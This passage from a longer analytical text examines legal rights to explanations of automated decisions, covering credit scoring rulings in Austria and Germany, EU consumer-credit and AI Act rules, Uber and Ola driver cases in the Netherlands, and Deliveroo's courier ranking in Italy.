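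### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The second case, C-203/22, began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in the proceedings as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, then called Bisnode. CK complained to the data protection authority, and a court eventually ruled that the agency had neither given her meaningful information about the logic involved nor properly justified why it could not. The agency still disclosed nothing further and referred her to the data it had already released. That data, according to heise online's *ECJ*, certified that her creditworthiness was very good, but nobody had explained why she was refused the contract.

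CK asked the Administrative Court in Vienna to enforce the ruling. *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, published by the Swiss banking-law centre CDBF, describes the detailed disclosure that the court thought she should get. The agency should hand over the data behind each factor, the formula, the value it had given CK on each factor, and the intervals within which different data earn the same value. It should also list the scores that other people had received under the same calculation rule in the six months before and after hers. CK could then have recalculated her own score with the formula and used the list to check whether the agency had really applied that formula. Instead of ordering this disclosure at once, the court asked the Court of Justice in February 2022 what the GDPR requires.

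Three years later, the Court of Justice of the European Union answered that the agency must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how, according to its press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Sending her only the algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. The Court also rejected a detailed description of every step. It suggested that a company might give her a counterfactual explanation by telling her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

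The Court held that an agency that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then balances the two sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. It also found that an Austrian provision generally excluding access where it would endanger a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR*, a 2025 blog article on the judgment, welcomes this as a first step but points out that consumers still have no direct entitlement to information that an agency claims is secret.

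The judgment settled the old dispute in favour of a right to explanation. It did not give CK an explanation, because the Court of Justice interprets European law and leaves the case itself to the national court. After three years of waiting, she had a definition of what the agency owed her, but her case was still open in Vienna.

### Whose objective the customer would learn

If Dun & Bradstreet had complied fully, CK would have known which facts raised or lowered her score and roughly by how much. She might also have learned what the score predicted, since "principles" is a broad word and a credit score is hard to explain without mentioning payment. The judgment does not expressly require the agency to define the outcome precisely, for instance by stating whether one late bill counts as a failure to pay.

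She would still not have known what the phone operator was optimising. One operator might earn €60 over the life of a contract if the customer pays, and lose €30 if she never pays, because it cuts her off after three months. By the same calculation as for the bank loan, its cut-off is 60 / (60 + 30), so it should accept anyone whose risk of not paying is below 67 per cent. A competitor might earn the same €60 but lose €540 if the customer doesn't pay, because it gives her a handset at the start. Its cut-off is 60 / (60 + 540), or 10 per cent. A customer with a 20 per cent risk should therefore be accepted by the first operator and refused by the second, although the agency has sent both the same score and would give her the same explanation.

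A low-value contract should therefore be easy to get, so it is odd that CK was refused one. The operator may have set a very strict cut-off, or applied the same rule to contracts of any value. Or the agency may have sent the operator a different score from the one it showed her. An explanation from the agency could confirm or rule out only this last possibility.

The counterfactual has the same problem. A bank that scores its own applicants can say "with €200 more income a month you would have got the loan", but an agency can say only that the score would have been higher. It needs the operator's cut-off to say whether the answer would have changed, and SCHUFA says it does not know its customers' conditions. The Court's suggestion works best when a single company scores and decides, but in both of its credit cases one company produced the score and another made the decision.

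### What courts have made of the judgment

In a circular to the financial services trade association on 11 March 2025, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), warned that explanations now had to meet a high standard. A general description of how credit scoring works would probably not be enough, because an explanation must address the individual's own case. The authority added that companies could face fines.

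LG Bayreuth (2025), a regional court in Bavaria, then applied the standard by ordering SCHUFA to tell a woman, for each piece of data it had used, what her score would have been without it. The court recognised that this method can hide the effect of similar items. For example, a model might give 95 per cent to people with no unpaid bills and 60 per cent to people with one or more. If a woman has three unpaid bills, removing any one of them leaves her score at 60, so the agency could truthfully report that each bill made no difference. The order therefore requires SCHUFA to group similar items that have no effect on their own and to give the score without the whole group, which in this example is 95.

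Recalculating a score without a given fact also doesn't show what the score would be if that fact were better. If an agency deletes someone's only credit card from the calculation, her score may fall because she now has no card history, but a newer or older card might have raised or lowered it. The method is therefore a poor guide to what she should do next, as are the principal reasons in an American notice.

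Other courts have focused on who is entitled to an explanation. In June 2026 Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), ruled on the case of a man whose credit score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. A lower court had granted him an explanation because a bad score could have led the company to refuse him payment by invoice or instalments. The higher court annulled that ruling because the right to an explanation requires a concrete decision that significantly affected him, and the lower court had not established that there was one.

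Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, also requires an actual disadvantage but makes it much easier to link that disadvantage to the score. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the court's ruling of 21 October 2026. A customer has to show that the agency sent a score to a company and that the company, or one affiliated with it, made an unfavourable contract decision at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive unless the agency casts doubt on this. SCHUFA's side argued that banks are legally obliged to assess creditworthiness themselves, but the judges answered that this duty does not show how much weight the score carries in practice.

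The case concerned a letter that SCHUFA sent a man in October 2023. It listed the scores for him that SCHUFA had given companies over the previous year, with ratings between "++" and "–" for types of data such as earlier payment problems and length of credit history. For enquiries from the same bank, his estimated probability of meeting his obligations varied between 2.13 and 22.43 per cent, and the letter did not explain why.

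The judges held that such a letter is insufficient if a decision of the relevant kind exists. SCHUFA must then explain the criteria behind each rating, how it weighs the types of data against one another, and any obvious puzzles, such as widely differing scores. This last requirement could reveal more than the others. The man's scores may have differed because his data changed between enquiries, or because SCHUFA used different models for different products. If it used different models, SCHUFA would have to say what each was for to answer truthfully.

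The court set aside the order the man had obtained in Dresden and sent his case and three similar ones back there, partly because the order was too vague. It had required SCHUFA to give the weights of the criteria that influence the score "most strongly" and to explain the score's *Aussagekraft*, or how informative it is. The judges also held that the GDPR gives no right to an explanation of *Aussagekraft*, because the right of access does not cover a model's scientific soundness, so he can learn how SCHUFA used his payment history without learning how well the score predicts whether he will pay.

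### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

By then SCHUFA had replaced the disputed score. In March 2026 it introduced what it calls the world's first completely transparent credit score. According to SCHUFA's website, the new score runs from 100 to 999 points and uses twelve criteria, each worth a number of points that consumers can add up themselves. Earlier SCHUFA scores used about 250 pieces of data, according to Huertas's *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, a client briefing from PwC's legal arm in Germany.

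Payment problems carry the largest penalties. Huertas reports that someone with none gets 264 points on this criterion, while someone who has just settled an overdue debt gets 100, rising to 135 after a year and 152 after two. Anyone can calculate from these figures that a settled debt lowers the score by 164 points at first and by 112 after two years. An unsettled debt is a constraint rather than a deduction, because SCHUFA calculates no score while it remains.

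Schauer's argument that a reason binds whoever gives it works better for a points table than for a complex model. A points table deducts the same number of points from everyone with a short credit history, and its scores can be explained without software that estimates afterwards which facts mattered.

Consumers have used the new information to dispute the criteria. The federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) collected complaints from March to May 2026 for *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026). These are striking cases selected from advice centres, and the federation warns that they do not show how common such problems are. One man with more than €300,000 available and no debts felt that his score of 695 damaged him. A 22-year-old objected that the score treated ordinary circumstances for a young person as risks. Others lost points for switching to a cheaper provider or moving house,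 and one person asked what their flat had to do with their finances.

Another complainant had noticed that the score rewards people for keeping a credit card for more than 15 years, and concluded that this only helps the banks. The complainant was guessing at the score's real objective from one criterion. People with old cards may well be people who pay their bills, so the criterion would suit a score that predicts payment, but it would also suit a bank that wanted loyal customers. The points table is consistent with both explanations, and distinguishing between them would require the data from which SCHUFA derived the points.

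The change from percentages to points may have obscured what the score predicts. SCHUFA says it made the change for clarity, and points are easier to add. But a percentage is the probability of some event, so a reader can ask which one, and is less likely to ask that about a score of 695 points. The new score also replaces six separate scores for industries such as banking, telecommunications and mail order, so a bank and a phone company now receive the same number even though they can lose money in quite different ways.

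SCHUFA has been more open about its constraints. Huertas reports that SCHUFA designed the score to be explainable, transparent, fair and open to influence by the consumer. SCHUFA says that the score still predicts well and that its corporate customers have confirmed this in tests. Huertas advises lenders to check for themselves, because a score with twelve criteria may separate good risks from bad ones less finely. SCHUFA has published a figure showing that 83 per cent of people stay in the same score class, but this measures agreement with the old score, and a lender needs to know how many people in each class go on to default. If SCHUFA had published how much accuracy it gave up for simplicity, it would have disclosed the kind of trade-off that Coyle and Weller had in mind.

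By March 2026 only about a quarter of the companies that had used SCHUFA's industry scores had switched to the new one, and companies may use the old ones until the end of 2028. A customer can add up her twelve numbers in SCHUFA's free app and then go to a bank that uses a different score. SCHUFA's statement that individuals and companies now see the same score is true only for companies that have switched.

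### Why SCHUFA changed its score

SCHUFA says it reformed its scores because the previous ones dated from 2016, small loans and comparison websites have become more common since then, and people want more control over their data. The company describes its new openness as voluntary, but Huertas writes that some commentators think the European rulings had made it unavoidable.

SCHUFA can hardly have designed and validated its new score in response to the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, because corporate customers could test and use the score from April 2025, only weeks after that ruling. The SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 came early enough to affect the score, and so did political developments. The explanatory part of a 2024 Bundestag bill refers both to that judgment and to the governing coalition's earlier promise to examine how credit scoring could become more transparent. The cabinet had approved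 the bill in February 2024, and by June SCHUFA had entered it in the parliamentary lobbying register as a law it was trying to influence.

SCHUFA also had commercial motives. SCHUFA and a subsidiary had 700,000 paying subscribers at the end of 2025, 83,000 more than a year earlier, according to BIIA's *SCHUFA Group revenue grows again in 2025*. SCHUFA plans to offer its paid products inside the free account. The plan gives it a good reason to attract people to an app, but a weaker reason to cut 250 pieces of data to twelve.

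Legal pressure is the most likely reason for that cut, even though no court or bill demanded it. An agency that expects to explain scores to any of some 68 million people can defend a model that adds up twelve numbers much more easily than a complicated one. If this is what happened, the prospect of an explanation mandate gave SCHUFA a reason to build a new system under the added constraint that ordinary people must be able to follow it, but it did not reveal the old system's objective.

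### Duties that began on 20 November 2026

The German rules that SCHUFA had anticipated took effect in November. Schaaf (2026) reports in *Schufa* that the agency has since had to disclose what influences its score most. The duty is in section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, which the Bundestag added through its *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026). A person can ask for the data and criteria behind her score, the relative weights of the most influential criteria, the scores themselves and the names of the companies that received them. She does not first have to show that she was refused a contract.

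She can also ask for the *Aussagekraft* (informative value) of her score, which the Bundesgerichtshof had found missing from the GDPR a month earlier. To explain what a score of 695 means to a bank, an agency would naturally state how many people with that score fail to pay and what it counts as failing to pay. That answer would disclose a target variable to the consumer. But the agency could instead write that 695 indicates "good" creditworthiness, and a court would have to decide whether that was enough.

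Section 37a also presupposes that the agency has a definite target. The agency must be able to show, using a recognised statistical method, that its data are relevant to the probability of "the specific behaviour", and nobody may process the resulting scores for other purposes. An agency that collected variables without knowing what they contributed, as the American car lenders did, would have trouble showing that relevance.

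Other parts of the section publicly prohibit scorers from using a person's age, sex, name, address data, social media data or the payments in and out of their bank account. German law therefore excludes the zip code ratings that led to Cherry being denied a petrol card in Atlanta. It may also exclude SCHUFA's deduction for a recent move, unless a court decides that the length of time at an address is not "address data". The digital industry association Bitkom (2026) objected that an absolute ban on address and account data would endanger established methods of fraud prevention and work against consumers. Bitkom has a point about some consumers. The man with €300,000 and no debts might have scored better if he had chosen to let an agency see his account. But this dispute is at least about a trade-off that legislators put in writing.

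Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, the European directive behind the German law, adds a duty for lenders from the same date. When a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can request a clear explanation from the lender, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and ask the lender to review the assessment. Because the lender has to explain how the processing affected its decision, she may learn about a cut-off that a credit agency does not know. This would not have helped CK, since an ordinary contract for phone service is not a credit agreement.

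Unlike any of the explanation duties, Article 18(1) of the directive states an objective. Lenders must assess creditworthiness in the interest of the consumer, to prevent irresponsible lending and over-indebtedness. A score that predicts payment serves this objective imperfectly, because someone may pay every instalment on time by borrowing elsewhere or going without necessities. If consumers and regulators can find out what a lender's system predicts, they can now compare it with the aim set by law.

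### The AI Act's question about optimisation

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, classes AI systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Its two relevant provisions have different audiences.

| Provision | Who must answer | Who receives the answer | What it must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 86 | The deployer, such as a bank | A person whom the decision seriously affects and who thinks it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights | The role of the AI system in the decision and the main elements of the decision |
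| Annex IV(2)(b) | The provider that builds the system or puts it on the market | Authorities that ask for the technical documentation | The general logic, the key design choices and their rationale, and what the system is "designed to optimise for" |

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already grant the same right, so consumers who apply for credit will mostly depend on the GDPR and the directive. CDBF expects the Dun & Bradstreet judgment to influence how courts read Article 86. If courts follow that judgment, people will learn how a system used their data and how it contributed to the result. The "main elements of the decision" might include a cut-off, but Article 86 does not mention the target variable.

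Annex IV of the AI Act almost explicitly requires providers to state the objective. A provider documenting what its scoring system optimises must at least choose between missed payments, default and profit, and an official can ask why it made that choice. But the provider is often an agency or software company, which cannot document how much each of its customers minds a bad debt. It is also uncertain whether a simple points table counts as an AI system under the Act. If it does not, SCHUFA's simplification will have made the criteria public and taken the score outside the only provision that requires providers to state the objective.

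Lenders and agencies may also have longer to prepare for the Act's documentation duty, which was originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for systems such as credit scoring until December 2027 at the latest, as part of a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus. The package also included changes to the GDPR, such as rewording Article 22 to clarify when companies may automate decisions about contracts. The Commission did not propose letting consumers see the documents that Annex IV requires.

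## Uber and Ola drivers in the Dutch courts

Uber both calculates scores and decides what to do with them, unlike the credit agencies in Austria and Germany. Its software chooses which driver to offer a trip, sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay, averages passengers' ratings and flags suspected fraud. Researchers call the use of software to assign, monitor, pay, rate or dismiss workers "algorithmic management". When a court orders Uber to explain one of these systems, Uber cannot refer the driver to another company for the cut-off score.

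Drivers for Uber and its Indian competitor Ola, most of them British, sued in Amsterdam because both companies controlled drivers' data from the Netherlands. Worker Info Exchange (WIE), a campaign group, brought the cases in support of members of the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU). Some drivers wanted evidence that software controlled their work closely enough to make them employees. Others had lost their accounts after accusations of fraud and wanted to know what they were supposed to have done.

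### The 2021 rulings

The Amsterdam District Court decided three cases in March 2021. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that the drivers could demand the logic behind a decision only if it fell under Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers fully automated decisions with significant effects.

The court rejected the request about matching because it saw no significant effect. Uber said its "batched matching" system groups nearby drivers and passengers and finds the optimal match within each group. *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber* (van Helden, 2021) lists the criteria Uber named while arguing that it owed no explanation: location, direction of travel, traffic, geographic factors, estimated time of arrival and drivers' stated preferences. The system also has a constraint that it never pairs drivers with a passenger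 who has given them one star.

Uber did not specify what "optimal" meant. Suppose a group contains two drivers and two passengers. In one pairing the passengers wait one minute and eight minutes, and in the other they both wait five. A system built to minimise total waiting would pick the first pairing, with nine minutes against ten, while one built to avoid long waits would pick the second. Both systems use the criteria on Uber's list, so the list does not show which aim Uber chose. It is more useful for ruling aims out. For example, a system built to share work evenly would need data on how long each driver had gone without a trip, which Uber did not mention.

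The dismissal case was about whether software had acted alone. Uber had accused four drivers of fraud. According to van Helden, the alleged offences were collecting cancellation fees by posing as both passenger and driver, and manipulating the app to identify expensive rides before accepting them. Uber said its software had only flagged suspected fraud, after which a specialised team investigated and two of its members had to agree before closing an account. The drivers did not contest this description, and Dutch civil procedure treats an uncontested statement as proven. The court therefore found meaningful human involvement and denied the drivers any explanation of the algorithm's logic.

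Ola did slightly worse than Uber, because the court ordered it to explain one kind of automated decision. The drivers had not proved, the court held, that Ola's earnings profiles, detection of irregularities or assignment of trips significantly affected them. But Ola also automatically deducted money for rides it considered invalid, and it had to disclose the main criteria for those deductions and the part each had played. Gellert and colleagues believed that no European court had previously recognised a right to this kind of explanation under the GDPR.

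The court also ordered the companies to hand over some data, which it could do without finding that a decision had been automated. Uber had to reveal the ratings for individual trips without identifying the passengers, according to ADCU's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory*. Ola had to give access to the information behind its earnings profiles and fraud scores, according to Eurofound's *Ola does not need to provide further information or data to drivers*.

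### Why the appeal court found the human review symbolic

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned much of this in three linked judgments. Metikoš (2023) reports in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch legal commentary, that the court granted most of the requests but rejected one driver's. The court still limited the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions, so the dismissed drivers' case depended on what Uber's staff had actually done.

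Uber said that a risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the drivers had no personal contact with anyone and no chance to give their side. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had talked to a driver after a first warning and a temporary block before deciding whether to make the block permanent. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* reports that Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge its reviewers had. European regulators' guidelines count human involvement as meaningful only if the person is authorised and competent to change the decision. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act".

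Two employees may have looked carefully at every file, but the court found that Uber had not proved it. This time, the drivers had challenged Uber's account.

On pricing, the court considered the whole system's effect on drivers' income. A few pence on one trip hardly matters, but Uber prices every trip, and the court described these prices as "successive decisions, each with financial consequences" that determine what a driver can earn. A pay system can halve someone's income without any one decision looking serious, whereas a lender's refusal of a loan is a single decision with an obvious effect.

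Uber and Ola also claimed trade secrecy. They argued that explaining how they detect fraud would help people avoid detection, according to Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer. The court considered it disproportionate to withhold everything from workers who had been penalised or dismissed without explanation. Metikoš adds that the companies could have protected their secrets by giving partial information. Uber could tell drivers that unnecessary detours count heavily towards a suspicion of fraud without revealing how long a detour has to be. The companies' argument is therefore a more convincing reason to withhold the cut-offs than the criteria.

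| System | What the drivers wanted | How the company resisted | What the appeal court ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's matching | How Uber used their data to assign trips | Denied any significant effect; claimed trade secrecy | Explain the part that automated decisions and profiling play in assigning work |
| Uber's upfront pricing | How Uber calculated the price of a trip | Claimed trade secrecy | Explain how personal data and profiling affect pay and prices |
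| Uber's ratings | How Uber arrived at their average ratings | Gave only a general description of its data | Explain the logic, and disclose internal profiles and performance tags |
| Uber's dismissals for fraud | Why Uber had closed their accounts | Said that staff had decided; claimed trade secrecy | Give the factors considered and their weights at an aggregate level |
| Ola's fraud probability scores | The information behind the scores and how Ola used them | Claimed trade secrecy; said disclosure would help people evade detection | Explain how the scores affect automated decisions on work and fares |
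| Ola's earnings profiles | The information behind the profiles and how Ola used them | Claimed trade secrecy | Explain how the profiles affect automated decisions on work and fares |

These orders require companies to disclose far more about a system than an American credit notice does, but they still concern how the system treats a driver. None expressly requires the company to state its target variable or how heavily it weighs each kind of error.

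For a fraud score, the missing costs could matter more than any criterion. Suppose that leaving a dishonest driver on the platform costs Uber £200, and suspending an honest one costs it £20, because other drivers can take most of the trips. As with a loan, Uber should then suspend anyone whose probability of fraud is above 20 / (20 + 200), or about 9 per cent. If Uber also counts the £600 that the honest driver would lose, the cut-off rises to 620 / (620 + 200), or about 76 per cent. A driver with a score of 30 per cent loses the account under the first rule but keeps working under the second, even though both rules use the same factors and weights.

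Metikoš objects mainly that the judgments exclude from the duty to explain any decision in which a person has the last word but an algorithm plays a crucial part. Austria's data protection authority had granted an explanation in such a case in 2020. Under the Dutch reading, a company can escape the duty by giving its reviewers real power to overrule the software. Drivers might then get better decisions, but they would lose the right to an explanation of the score that put them under suspicion.

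### What Uber disclosed after losing

Uber responded to the dismissal judgment by sending more information about the human review that the court had just called symbolic. It gave no meaningful information about the profiling or the factors behind the automated part of the decision, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*. On 5 October 2023 the district court ruled that Uber had failed to comply in the cases of two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. The penalty was €4,000 a day with no upper limit, and by then Uber owed €584,000, or 146 days of penalties.

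Uber had again argued that the decisions were not automated and that it had to protect its security and trade secrets. The judge, R.A. Dudok van Heel, thought Uber might have another motive, that it did not want to give "an insight into its business and revenue model". She was speculating, but this is the kind of disclosure that Coyle and Weller expected an explanation to force. In a statement quoted in *Uber slow on algo transparency* (2023), Uber replied that specially trained staff had reviewed the accounts.

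The penalties do not seem to have produced a public explanation. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), an entry in an EU agency's database, records no appeal, disclosure or settlement after the penalty ruling. Uber had already said that the April judgments concerned only "a few specific drivers" whose accounts it closed between 2018 and 2020. If a company treats each order as applying only to the drivers named in it, it can lose repeatedly without telling other drivers anything.

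In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for similar conduct on a much larger scale. The fine covered automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022, and Uber's failure to tell drivers enough about those decisions. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by France's data protection authority, CNIL. The Dutch authority found that Uber's software had temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* records that Uber has stopped the violations and appealed against the fine.

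Uber denies that it ever automated permanent removals. It told Reuters that it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The fine does not settle the earlier dispute about the team in Kraków, because the authority's finding on suspected fraud concerned temporary suspensions.

Five years of litigation and regulatory action have made some of Uber's criteria public. Besides the matching criteria, drivers now know that Uber has treated as fraud unnecessary detours, trips accepted with no intention of completing them, false cancellation fees and tampering with the app. These criteria emerged from accusations, Uber's defence and the regulator's case, rather than from the explanations the appeal court ordered. Drivers still do not know how the software recognises an unnecessary detour, how much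 each sign adds to the suspicion of fraud, or what score or average rating triggered a suspension.

### Records instead of explanations

The right of access also entitles drivers to a copy of their data, and the appeal court strengthened that entitlement. Uber had sent some of the information as PDFs, and WageIndicator reports that the court said these were not a "structured, common, and machine-readable form". The format matters to anyone who wants to analyse thousands of trips.

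The companies had tried to block this use of the data in 2021. They argued that drivers were abusing their rights by collecting data to strengthen their bargaining position, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*. The court disagreed, and WIE later made access requests for hundreds of drivers and pooled the data it received.

In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns, Stein and colleagues used these records to study Uber's pay and pricing in the UK. Their data covered more than 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers between 2016 and 2024. Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver. The researchers worked in WIE's offices to find out what the columns meant and consulted drivers on what to measure.

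They wanted to know what had changed after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, which began in London in February 2023. Before that, Uber calculated fares from time and distance and kept a fixed commission, at first 20 per cent and later 25. Under dynamic pricing, it sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Uber also stopped showing drivers what passengers had paid and barred them from asking. The files it sent in response to access requests still included the fares.

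To calculate Uber's share, the researchers had to match payments to trips by comparing times, because the files had no common trip number. There was also a year-long gap in the fare data, because the column for the passenger's fare stopped showing it in February 2022 and became usable again only when dynamic pricing began.

| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After dynamic pricing |
|---|---|---|
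| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's revenue per hour of driving, after paying the driver | £8.47 | £11.70 |
| Drivers' hourly pay, counting all time available for work | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Drivers' hourly pay, counting only time on a trip or driving to a pick-up | £37.01 | £35.91 |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after. They are adjusted for inflation but do not subtract drivers' costs, such as fuel and insurance. Of the 114 drivers with records throughout both years, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more.

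Uber now keeps more than half the fare on some trips, and on others it pays the driver more than the passenger paid. Its share also rises with the fare, so its revenue can grow while its average percentage stays the same. On a £10 trip and a £40 trip, a fixed commission of 25 per cent gives Uber £12.50 in total. If Uber instead takes 10 per cent of the cheaper fare and 40 per cent of the more expensive one, the average of the two percentages is still 25, but Uber receives £1 and £16, or £17 in total.

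Uber had responded to press reports of very high shares by saying that they were "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that its share had been stable for years. The study's mean supports the claim of stability, but a stable average doesn't show whether drivers benefit when passengers pay more. Since around the end of 2024, Uber has shown drivers a weekly average of its share, but no figure for each trip. Unlike the researchers, Uber subtracts passenger discounts and third-party fees from its share when calculating the average.

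The 38 per cent rise in Uber's hourly revenue after driver pay needs some caution. The earlier figure covers January 2020 to February 2022, which includes the pandemic, and according to the study Uber took only 20 per cent before 2021. The researchers describe adjusting drivers' pay for inflation but not this measure, so general inflation may explain part of the rise. They also warn that their design cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, because passenger demand and the number of drivers changed too. Their volunteers came from some 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK, and people who sign up with a campaign group may be unusually dissatisfied. The finding that Uber's share varied is more secure, since a fixed commission could not have produced that variation.

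### What the records reveal about the objective

Under the old commission, drivers could be confident that Uber gained from a higher fare only if they did too. The records show that this link no longer exists. Explanations of individual fares and dismissals had not revealed that Uber keeps a larger share of expensive fares, a pattern visible only by comparing many trips.

At least two objectives could produce the pattern. Uber may be trying to raise its profit by charging what passengers will pay, offering drivers as little as they will accept, and taking an occasional loss to keep a customer. Or it may be trying to complete as many trips as possible, using money from expensive trips to raise pay on trips that drivers would otherwise refuse, while keeping its average share near 25 per cent. Profit is the target in the first case and a constraint in the second. To tell them apart, an investigator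 would need Uber's instructions to the pricing system, or an experiment that varied pay on otherwise similar trips.

The two measures of hourly pay differ in how they treat waiting time. The Employment Tribunal, whose view the UK Supreme Court upheld in 2021, counted all the time a driver is logged in and available as working time. Uber pays only for time spent carrying passengers or driving to collect them. In most months since 2023, drivers in the study spent more time waiting for a job than carrying passengers. Uber loses fares when it has too few drivers, but extra drivers cost it very little because it doesn't pay them to wait. A system designed to minimise only Uber's costs would therefore allow a great deal of idle time. The records show the idle time, but not whether anyone at Uber decided how much of it was acceptable.

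Pooled trip records can also show how regular the new pay rule is. Binns and colleagues trained statistical models on one year's trips and used them to predict pay in the next, with more than 60 variables such as distance, duration and time of day. They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 on 2022, but one trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023, so drivers could suddenly no longer rely on experience to judge what a trip should pay. A model trained on 2023 scored 0.89 on 2024, so dynamic pay follows a fairly stable pattern, which outsiders with enough pooled records can learn without Uber's help. This fits Uber's statement that pay depends mainly on the trip. Uber could still be making small adjustments for individual drivers, because distance and duration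 account for so much of the variation in pay that such adjustments would barely affect the score.

Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, has told investors more about Uber's aim than drivers learned through their requests. On the earnings call for the last quarter of 2023, he described a focus on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' preferences and patterns of behaviour. Uber says that it does not adjust the price of a trip to an individual driver's behaviour. Both statements could be true. If the matching system sends badly paid trips to drivers who usually accept them, their income depends on their behaviour even though each trip's price does not. An explanation limited to the pricing system would not show this, but records of which trips Uber offered to which drivers could.

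Records are an imperfect alternative to explanation. The company designs the files and can change them, as the missing year shows. The drivers in the study also depended on an organisation that was willing to make requests, complain when Uber resisted and protect years of sensitive data. Binns and colleagues therefore also favour laws requiring routine disclosure. New York and Chicago publish data on ride-hailing trips, and a 2024 Colorado law requires platforms to tell drivers the fare, distance and direction before they accept a ride.

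### The 2026 claim over dynamic pay

WIE's latest case asks the court to stop the pay system and compensate drivers. In November 2025 its international arm sent Uber a formal letter demanding an end to dynamic pay, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's notice *Court case against Uber for unfair pay set by AI algorithm* (2025). In September 2026 it filed a collective claim in Amsterdam relating to about 241,000 drivers. TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* lists seven countries and several alleged breaches of the GDPR, including automated decisions on pay and work and the use of drivers' data to develop AI.

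The consultancy Oxera, commissioned by the claimant, estimated that affected UK drivers had lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021 and that their hourly pay had fallen by £3.44 in real terms. It put the annual loss in the Netherlands at €7,500 since 2022. These estimates cannot directly confirm the Binns results, because WIE dates the gradual move to dynamic pay from 2020, while Binns and colleagues compare the years before and after February 2023.

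Uber rejects the allegations. In a statement reported in the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over 'soulless' and 'scary' AI algorithm*, it says that fares depend on real-time trip information, such as duration and destination, and that a driver's history of accepting or refusing trips does not affect the pay offered. It also says that dynamic pricing lets it pay more for less attractive trips. Somebody could check this aim by comparing what Uber offered for unpopular trips before and after the change and how many drivers still refused them. The legal claim was still pending in late 2026.

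## Food delivery couriers in Italy and the EU Platform Work Directive

The Dutch courts decided what Uber and Ola owed to particular drivers. In Bologna, three trade unions challenged a delivery company's ranking of its whole workforce, and Italian law let them do so without identifying anyone the ranking had harmed. Unions have since used a 2022 Italian law to demand that companies disclose the aims and logic of such systems. Under a European directive, workers' representatives across the EU are to receive similar information, but most governments have not yet put it into national law.

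### How Deliveroo's couriers queued for shifts

Deliveroo, a restaurant meal delivery company, treated its Italian couriers as self-employed. They could book shifts in advance or log in to the app when a shift had room. On 31 December 2020, Bologna's labour court ruled that the booking system was discriminatory (Tribunale di Bologna, 2021).

Every Monday at 11 a.m., Deliveroo opened the following week's shift calendar to the 15 per cent of couriers with the best statistics. The next 25 per cent could book from 3 p.m. and everyone else from 5 p.m., by which time the earlier groups had taken many of the shifts. One courier who had been in all three groups told the court that he could book up to 40 hours in the first, 13 to 17 in the second, and one or two in the third. These figures were his own estimate, but Deliveroo's witness agreed that couriers in the first group had more choice.

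Deliveroo calculated the statistics from two criteria, reliability and participation, over 14 recent working days. Reliability fell when a courier booked a shift and did not log in within its first 15 minutes. Participation depended on how often a courier was available between 8 and 10 p.m. from Friday to Sunday, when most people order meals.

Deliveroo set its cut-offs as shares of the workforce, so couriers had no fixed score to aim for. Even if every courier had become more reliable, 60 per cent would still have booked last. A law requiring Deliveroo to write down its cut-offs, as some American states require warehouses to do with their quotas, would have revealed only these shares. The courier who testified had dropped from the second group to the third when his reliability fell from 86 to 81 per cent.

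Deliveroo ignored almost every reason for missing a shift. Suppose reliability was the share of booked shifts a courier attended, and two couriers each missed three of their 20 booked shifts. One overslept three times, while the other had flu for two shifts and was on strike for the third. Both would score 17 out of 20. If Deliveroo had left lawful absences out of the calculation, the second courier would have scored 17 out of 17.

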